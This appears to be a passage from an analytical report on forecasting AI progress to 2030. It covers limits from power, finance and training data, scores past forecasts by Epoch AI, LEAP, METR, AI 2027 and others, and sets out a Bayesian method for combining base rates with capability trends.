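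Requests for power are a poor guide to how much AI companies will use. Developers often apply to several utilities and build at whichever connects them first. When AEP Ohio tightened its requirements for applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

### Money

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that capital spending by the data center builders Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

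Lenders were willing to finance AI compute, at least until the autumn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and most of those lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest. Lenders who had no guarantee and would be repaid last wanted 8.5 percent. Paying that higher rate on the whole sum would have been a minor burden. It would have added less than $1 billion a year in interest, while Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was running at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter.

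Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the first limit reached. AI shares later fell, and the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make new equity more expensive and lenders more cautious, but they don't by themselves cancel orders. Loans signed since November are a better test of whether financing is still available. The guarantees from Google and Broadcom should be treated with some caution, though, because both companies profit from the same boom as Anthropic. Disappointing AI revenue would weaken the borrower and its guarantors at the same time.

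Over a longer period, money does look likely to limit growth in compute. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by about the middle of 2029. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's compute did too, which Epoch AI calculates would require capital spending to more than double every year. Even doubling would take it from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8 percent of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

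### Training data

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, roughly 30 times the largest training sets then known. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times the text would support a model 30 times larger and a training run with 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ operations. On the fivefold trend, the largest run would pass that size in the autumn of 2028.

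This limit is less firm than the others. Images, audio and video could raise it, and with them included, Epoch AI estimates a limit between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations, a range too wide to be much use as a bound. Models can also generate training text themselves, and reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs web pages. In the same study, Epoch AI expected delays in passing data between chips to cap training runs at 3 × 10³⁰ operations or more, which is higher than anything in the table.

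### How earlier limit forecasts fared

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested a trend OpenAI had reported in 2018, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. If the trend continued and compute prices stayed constant, the largest run would cost more than the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and more than U.S. annual GDP by June 2026. Halving the price of compute every two years would only delay the GDP date to May 2027. At that rate of growth, a single model would also need every AI chip in every data center for three years by the end of 2025. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected it already had.

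Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend was unaffordable. Had it continued, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. But compute still grew very fast. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that it had doubled every six months since the start of deep learning, and later data on language models give a doubling time of 5.2 months. Lohn and Musser expected progress to come to rely on better algorithms and specialized applications, and advised the government to prioritize talent over computing power. Companies instead raised training budgets about 3.5-fold a year. An analyst who concluded that AI would soon slow down because the old trend was unaffordable would have been badly wrong.

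Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded, more optimistically, that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year and reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, with power the first limit and chips the second. Growth has been faster than that so far. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in the spring of 2029. Epoch AI estimates that a run of that size needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. The forecast can't be scored until 2030, and checking it before then is getting harder because companies have published little about their largest runs since early 2025.

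RAND's *Policy Currents* (2025), a newsletter from February of that year, projected that AI data centers would need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the total for 2025 at about 21 GW. That was about right, since the 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents in use or on their way to data centers at the end of 2025 would need between 18 and 31 GW, at 1.1 to 1.57 kilowatts each. Reaching 68 GW from 21 would take growth of 80 percent a year for two years, which is plausible given that OpenAI's own capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. The projection of 327 GW is much more doubtful because it depends on chip supply continuing to grow exponentially. It is also only an estimate of demand, so it gives no reason to think that anyone will supply that much power.

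Demand forecasts of this kind have gone wrong before. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, planners in the Pacific Northwest assumed that electricity use would keep growing 7 percent a year, as it had for twenty years. The Washington Public Power System began building five nuclear plants to meet the expected shortage. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend, only one plant was finished, and in 1983 the utility defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts.

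### Must exponential inputs slow, and would capability slow with them?

The sceptics' case rests partly on arithmetic, since no input can grow fivefold a year for long in an economy that grows a few percent. The calculations above suggest that growth in training compute will reach the limits of power, money and text data between 2028 and 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that compute will then grow three to four times more slowly, so scaling equal to that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. It suggests that if AI has not reached some critical level before the slowdown, getting there might take decades. It also argues that reinforcement learning is unlikely to fill the gap, because current methods may mostly draw out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining.

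Epoch AI agrees that compute growth will have to slow but expects no "wall", partly because chips last for years. If the computing power bought each year has been growing 2.5-fold, the latest year's chips provide about 60 percent of the world's total. If budgets then froze and each dollar bought 30 percent more computing power every year, the total would still grow by 78 percent in the first year and about fourfold in three years, ignoring chips that wear out. On the old trend it would have grown almost sixteenfold in three years. Algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year would multiply the value of the chips by 22 over the same period, for a combined gain of about 90-fold with no increase in yearly spending.

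That figure is probably too high, because Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that gains from algorithms would slow along with compute. More spending on reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research could offset some of the slowdown, though both also need chips. Serving models more efficiently also gets more out of the same chips. Epoch AI found that the number of AI agents the world's chips could run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

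For the 2030 question, when growth slows matters more than whether it must eventually slow. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before any of these limits clearly slows growth. Physical limits are therefore a weak objection to that forecast, but a strong one to any forecast that needs the compute trend to last until 2030. An analyst who thinks automating AI research will take another three or four years of full-speed scaling should lower their estimate for 2030, because the last year or two of that scaling will probably not happen.

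### Signs that a limit is binding

Missed construction dates would be the earliest warning. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Google's Goodnight site would reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and QTS's Cedar Rapids campus would reach 3.5 million that November, followed by Hyperion in January 2028. A delay at one site would be weak evidence, because Epoch AI's dates for even the largest sites can be off by three months or more. Delays of six months at several of them would suggest a common cause, such as a shortage of transformers or grid connections. Epoch AI did not expect any site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, so the lack of a new record before then would not be evidence of a limit.

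The next sign would be new computing capacity growing well below 2.5-fold a year for several quarters, after Rubin chips have had time to ship. Rental prices would help identify the cause. Rising prices during such a slowdown would probably mean a physical shortage, while falling prices would mean that customers or investors had lost interest. In the first months of 2026, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent while supply kept growing fast, which points to strong demand. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's users ran into stricter limits and more outages as a result.

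Slower progress in the models would be the last effect to appear. Chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, a large training run takes perhaps six more, and the company then has to test the model. A shortage that began in early 2029 would therefore show up in capability measurements around the end of that year at the earliest, and better algorithms could hide it for longer.

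## How both methods have scored on AI so far

Forecasters have made many dated predictions about AI since 2022, and enough have come due to compare the two methods. Forecasts that depend on chips or power running short can't be tested until about 2028. A prediction has resolved only if the event has happened or the deadline has passed. Changing the date doesn't resolve a prediction, because it doesn't show whether the old date or the new one was right.

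### Capability

The largest test began in 2022 with a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger and colleagues found that the specialists and superforecasters in it barely changed each other's minds about AI. The 169 participants answered questions on 172 topics, 38 of which have now resolved. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave the scores that models achieved a chance of between 7 and 20 percent, and the specialists between 21 and 44 percent.

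Across all four questions, the superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent and the specialists 24.6 percent. If these are the chances they gave AI of doing at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated group would have averaged about 50 percent, because results should fall above and below its median forecast equally often.

The same people were too hopeful about other technologies. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Routinely discounting promised technologies would have improved their climate forecasts but made their AI forecasts worse.

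The institute also scored two mechanical forecasts, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either. The group's median forecast did slightly better than assuming no change but showed no sign of beating the trend forecast. This is the cleanest comparison of methods available, though it covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

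People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, 421 volunteers forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five tests. They did worst on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Some of those who explained their answers had disregarded the trend because the problems looked hard.

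In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In the spring 2026 round, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest task that an AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, with medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

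Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The LEAP experts had been closer, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

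| Forecast | Made | Main method | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) score of 40% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | Mixed, 421 volunteers | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Cybench score of 62% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | Mixed, same volunteers | 82% | 20 points low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) score of 88% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | Mixed, same volunteers | 80.9% | 7 points high |
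| FrontierMath score of 32% by end of 2026 | August 2025 | Todd, between two trends | 94% by September 2026 | At least 62 points low |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, about 2054 | December 2024 | Expert opinion | September 2026 | 28 years late |
| AI matches superforecasters, November 2026 | By January 2026 | Trend | Probably July 2026 | 4 months late |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 to 3.5 hours at end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Mixed, LEAP | 3.1 hours on May 8 | Open, very likely low |
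| 50% time horizon of 24 hours at end of 2026 | January 2026 | Trend, adjusted upward | About 40 hours in November | Open, so far 1.7 times too low |

The forecast of when AI would match superforecasters concerns ForecastBench, on which AI systems and people predict the same events. Longterm Wiki records that a straight-line projection put the date at November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that this had probably happened. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, supports that finding with a separate contest, in which professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that chance could easily explain.

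Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. That forecast looked too low by early March, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. The measurement's 95 percent interval was so wide that, from that measurement alone, the model might have barely improved on the previous one's five hours. But Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 that would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

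Faisal reports that by November the best models had a time horizon of about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the January forecast was about 0.7 doublings too low and the March revision at least 1.3 doublings too high. The year isn't over and METR has changed its tasks, so neither number is final, but the March revision seems to have been further off than the January forecast.

An analyst extending a trend in January would have had to choose one of METR's three fits. A year of growth from five hours gives 18 hours with the fit to all models since 2019, 35 hours with the fit to models since 2023, and 87 hours with the fit to models since 2024. The 2023 fit came closest, because growth had accelerated, but by less than the 2024 fit implied.

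Some forecasts of rapid progress have failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rated about 6 percent likely. That deadline is now very close, and METR thought it unlikely that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

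### Aschenbrenner and Kannegieter

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and decide which country dominated the world. He used "AGI" to mean AI that could do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. Kannegieter (2024) replied two months later in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare. The reply broke the argument into its assumptions, so each can be scored separately.

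| Subject | Aschenbrenner | Kannegieter | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | GPT-4 was about as able as a smart high-schooler | Models fail at jobs teenagers can do, so a single scale misleads | Favors Kannegieter: abilities remain very uneven |
| Reasoning | Models can think and reason | They match patterns, and GPT-4 fails at five-digit arithmetic | Favors Aschenbrenner: AI has solved major open problems |
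| Training data | Companies will find a way around a shortage | Good public text may run out around 2028, with no proven substitute | Open, though no shortage has stopped progress yet |
| Reliability | Mentions "hallucination" once in 165 pages | Fabricated answers have no known fix and make AI researchers useless | Mixed |
| "Unhobbling" | Tools and step-by-step reasoning will make models far more useful | These methods will inherit the same weaknesses | Favors Aschenbrenner |
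| AGI by 2027 | Plausible | Too soon without further innovation | Open |

Kannegieter was right that AI would remain unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests. But Kannegieter also expected that an AI that built even occasional errors into its research would soon be useless. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of its longer research tasks when nobody helps them, yet its researchers keep giving them harder tasks. People and software can check the results, and a company can discard the bad ones.

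The dispute over "unhobbling" mattered most for the forecast. Kannegieter wrote that scale alone would not produce AGI in three years "without additional innovation". Within months, in September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which began the steeper of the two trends that Epoch AI later found. Kannegieter could fairly call these models the missing innovation, but Aschenbrenner had included such advances in his projection. Kannegieter had also judged the paradigm largely by what GPT-4 could not do that summer.

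Neither writer used either method in pure form. Kannegieter argued mostly from technical obstacles and said little about how often past forecasts had failed. The reply did cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060, but in the surveys scored so far, researchers expected much slower progress than actually occurred. Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis.

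### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates often enough that people cite it as proof both that AI forecasts keep moving later and that they keep moving earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, the year they considered most likely. Their median dates, which gave even odds of arrival before or after, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's own median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing.

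The most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and 45 percent to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 percent.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old one had. The group explained that this was partly because the new model included a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change as a move from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. According to Longterm Wiki, the group complained that major newspapers had made the delay look larger than it was by comparing its old most likely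 year with its new median.

Forecast dates moved slightly earlier in August 2026, when Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all moved their dates to 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. That month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, covered experts who were moving their dates earlier, and the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thought many people were reacting to news they should have absorbed months earlier.

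None of these predicted dates has yet been shown to be right or wrong. They are weak evidence that AI is coming sooner, because the same METR assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for Lifland and colleagues' revision and prompted many of the other revisions.

The parts of *AI 2027* that can be scored so far show mixed results. Todd cites the *AI 2027* group's own finding that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam scores the scenario far lower, comparing it with work inside companies. By that measure, its implied time horizons were more than 110 times too long at both OpenAI and Google. Like Naam's other ratios, these compare a projected test result with messier work, so they exaggerate the error in the forecast of test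 results. They are a better guide to how wrong a manager would have been to plan around the scenario's numbers.

### Use and effect

Forecasters have predicted revenue more often than any other measure of AI use, and nearly all of their forecasts were too low. The 421 volunteers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would follow its trend and double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

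Surveys of businesses and workers show slower change. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The two results are compatible because a big company counts as one business but employs many people, and some employees use AI that their employer hasn't adopted.

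In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. This counts against forecasts like that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who thought in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but the software industry as a whole was still far below that in September. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen months.

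LEAP's forecasts of AI use were more modest and have been slightly too low. Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports the panel's forecast for the end of 2030. Reaching it would take growth of about 26 percent a year from the 2025 figure, which looks well within reach.

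AI has had few effects so far that statisticians can measure. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. The 421 volunteers expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

### Did trends win on capability and history on use?

Forecasts that extended measured trends in AI capability have been more accurate than those based on general forecasting skill or opinion. But they were still mostly too low, because progress kept speeding up. Todd placed several forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress followed the faster one. An analyst who treated a trend's continuation as the optimistic case would have been wrong repeatedly.

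The history of slow adoption was a good guide to profits, jobs and GDP, which all barely moved, but a poor guide to spending. A few companies and professions, above all in software, adopted AI so heavily that revenue from it beat even enthusiasts' forecasts, while most businesses had yet to start using it. Some of the correct forecasts based on history were also easy to make, because "no large effect within two years" is a safe forecast for almost any technology, and many people who expected fast progress in capability made the same forecast.

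That pattern matters for security because a single intelligence agency could adopt AI as intensively as a software company while the rest of the government lagged, and an average across all agencies would hide the difference. The 421 volunteers also made one of their worst forecasts on the question most closely related to weapons. They gave a 30 percent chance that in 2025 OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of how much its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise.

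### Who made the forecasts, and who decides if they came true

The volunteers heard about the survey mainly through social media and a newsletter on AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The volunteers predicted AI's test scores well, but those who expected a later date were just as accurate as those who expected 2030. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk. A forecaster's accuracy on next year's test scores is therefore poor evidence about whether to trust their forecast for 2030.

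Writers who publish scorecards may also differ from those who don't. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and an article showing that everyone underestimated AI supports that case. To Todd's credit, the article includes an embarrassing miss, a 7 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

Even careful forecasters have trouble with resolution rules. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that LEAP's experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released.

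Whether a time-horizon forecast proves right can depend on the choice of statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent, or double their 80 percent horizons. With the doubled horizons, LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026 would already have been wrong by May, instead of only close to being wrong.

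The AGI questions are vaguer still. The 2022 tournament's version resolves in 2030 based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent. LEAP's version depends on whether most of its own panelists agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of it happening by 2050, which implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050. An earlier LEAP question asked people to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) criticized the question's framing. Other critics noticed that panelists had been predicting how the panel would later vote rather than estimating the chance of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute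 then revised its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

There are also far fewer independent tests than resolved questions. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that AI would do so well on all four. The specialists' figures would imply about 1 in 500, so the results would favor the specialists by a factor of about 65. But the same advances in language models raised all four scores. If the four results were one event, the chances would be no lower than 2.3 percent by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6 percent by the specialists', and the factor would fall below 4.

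Nearly every forecast scored here also covers the same few years, when progress was unusually fast. Forecasters who tend to expect rapid change would look good in any such period, just as skeptics would have in the 1970s. None of the resolved forecasts concerned when an army or intelligence service would put AI into regular use, so on that question the civilian record is only a substitute.

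## Combining the two into one estimate

Since trends have done better on capability and history on use, an analyst can combine the two methods in four steps:

1. Take a base rate for the capability.
2. Update it on the evidence about today's AI.
3. Lower the result for shortages and slowdowns that the evidence does not yet reflect.
4. Estimate use and then effect, each on the assumption that the previous step has happened.

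Inputs below that have no named source are illustrative, and an analyst should replace them with their own.

### From 5 percent to 50 percent

Laplace's rule gave 4 chances in 75, or about 5 percent, that AI will be able to do all the work of a frontier research team by the end of 2030. The analyst can revise this estimate with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds are 4 to 71. The analyst multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. For the result to be even odds, the ratio has to be 71 ÷ 4, or about 18.

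A ratio of 18 is hard to justify. Suppose an analyst thinks that if automation is coming by 2030, there was a 60 percent chance of seeing AI as good as today's by now. To get a ratio of 18, the analyst would also have to think that the chance was only about 3.4 percent if automation is not coming by 2030.

Whether 3.4 percent is reasonable depends on how long success would take if it did not come by the end of 2030. In that case, Laplace's rule gives a 12 percent chance of success in 2031–2040, 17 percent in 2041–2060 and 71 percent after 2060. If automated research were still more than 34 years away, it would be surprising to see AI in 2026 that finishes week-long programming tasks and solves famous mathematical problems. The table shows three interpretations of the evidence, meaning everything known about AI in December 2026, including AI's weak judgment.

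| | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing today's AI if automation comes by 2030 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| If it comes in 2031–2040 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| If it comes in 2041–2060 | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| If it comes after 2060 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.2 | 18 | 49 |
| **Estimate from a 5% start** | **19%** | **50%** | **74%** |
| Estimate from a 13% start (counting from 2000) | 30% | 59% | 79% |
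| Estimate from a 1.1% start (Davidson's) | 7% | 36% | 65% |

The weak reading suits someone who thinks judgment is a separate problem that could take decades to solve. History partly supports this view, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and AI still can't run a laboratory by itself. The strong reading suits someone who takes METR's assessment of Anthropic at face value. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The middle reading is easier to defend than either. Unlike chess programs, which could only play chess, today's models already do much of the work in question. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would justify the strong reading.

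The starting probability matters less than the argument about 1956 and 2000 might suggest. A lower base rate implies a longer expected wait, which makes today's AI more surprising and raises the likelihood ratio. On the middle reading, the ratio is 51 for a starting probability of 1.1 percent and about 10 for one of 13 percent, which gives final estimates of 36 and 59 percent. Using a ratio of 18 for both would give 16 and 73 percent.

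Forecasters' published updates imply likelihood ratios much smaller than 18. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes raising the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30, which implies a ratio of about 2.4. But the 15 percent estimate already reflected years of AI progress, so the ratio measures only the effect of newer evidence. Applying it to the 5 percent base rate would leave out nearly all AI progress since 1956.

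For their November update, Lifland and colleagues took the simulated futures from their existing model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these futures was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May. This method is sound if the model is right. But their August forecasts had given such a speedup very little chance, and a surprise that large is also evidence that the model is wrong. They looked for the mistake and came to no firm conclusion.

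### Counting the same evidence twice

The table applies one ratio to all the evidence because separate ratios for each measurement are easy to misuse. Suppose the growth in time horizons and the growth in Epoch AI's capability index each warrant a ratio of 5. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 25, raising the 5 percent to 58 percent. If both rose for the same reason, the second would add almost no evidence, and the result would be 22 percent. The accelerations Epoch AI found probably overlap in this way, since reasoning models seem to have driven all of them.

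Even experienced forecasters can mistake related estimates for independent ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project projected when AI could replace a company's programmers, using three starting points, which were how much AI speeds up coding, how much AI companies earn, and time horizons. The dates nearly matched. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods had agreed "independently" and became slightly more confident. But all three used the same model of AI progress, and the same person had chosen the inputs. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. The match is some evidence, since the dates could have differed, but it is much weaker evidence than a match between three separate forecasts would be.

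*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a simple example of why overlapping evidence matters. Two experts forecast a coin whose bias could be anything, and each has seen one flip come up heads. Using Laplace's rule, each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3, which is right if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads, and the combined forecast should be 3/4.

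To correct for this, forecasters often convert each probability to the logarithm of its odds, average the results, multiply by a number greater than one, and convert back to a probability. If three analysts say 60, 70 and 80 percent, the average comes to 71 percent, and a multiplier of 1.5 raises it to 79. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), this method clearly beat others in a large geopolitical forecasting contest. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters know different amounts. Analysts of AI mostly read the same few reports, so their average needs little or no adjustment.

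Averaging the base rate with a trend forecast would also be a mistake. The 5 percent base rate deliberately leaves out the trend, so the two aren't competing estimates from the same evidence. An average would pull the answer toward 5 percent no matter how strong the evidence became.

Averaging forecasts of different events is worse still. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace programmers was mid-2028. METR's February model put 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032. The average falls in 2030 and doesn't forecast either event, though it looks like a forecast that the 2030 deadline will just be met.

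### Subtracting for limits

The middle reading gives 50 percent before accounting for shortages. Shortages of chips, power and money are likely to slow the growth of compute between 2028 and 2030, so they mainly reduce the chance of automation late in the period. If 20 of the 50 points fall in 2029 and 2030, and slower growth removes a quarter of those, 45 percent remains. Including the 15 percent chance of a long deliberate slowdown, used earlier as an illustration, lowers the estimate to 38 percent. The same deductions lower the weak reading to 15 percent and the strong reading to 56 percent.

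An analyst who uses a published forecast date should check which limits on growth it already includes. In METR's February model, growth in compute and research staff slows after 2029, so pushing its 2032 date back because of a power shortage would count the same slowdown twice.

### A mixture of three futures

An analyst can also start from the trend and consider how it might develop. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three paths, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The analyst gives each path a weight, estimates the chance of automated research on that path, multiplies the two, and adds up the results.

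Survey answers can supply the weights. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to divide 100 percent among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The table uses the economists' averages.

| Path | Weight | Chance of automated research by end of 2030 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend slows, for any reason | 38.6% | 15% | 5.8% |
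| Trend continues | 47.4% | 65% | 30.8% |
| Trend speeds up | 14.0% | 95% | 13.3% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50%** |

The weights fit imperfectly because the survey's scenarios describe how good AI will be in 2030, and the rapid one requires robots that can help in any home or factory. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. METR's results already exceed that on cleaner tasks, so 38.6 percent is probably too much weight for the slow path now.

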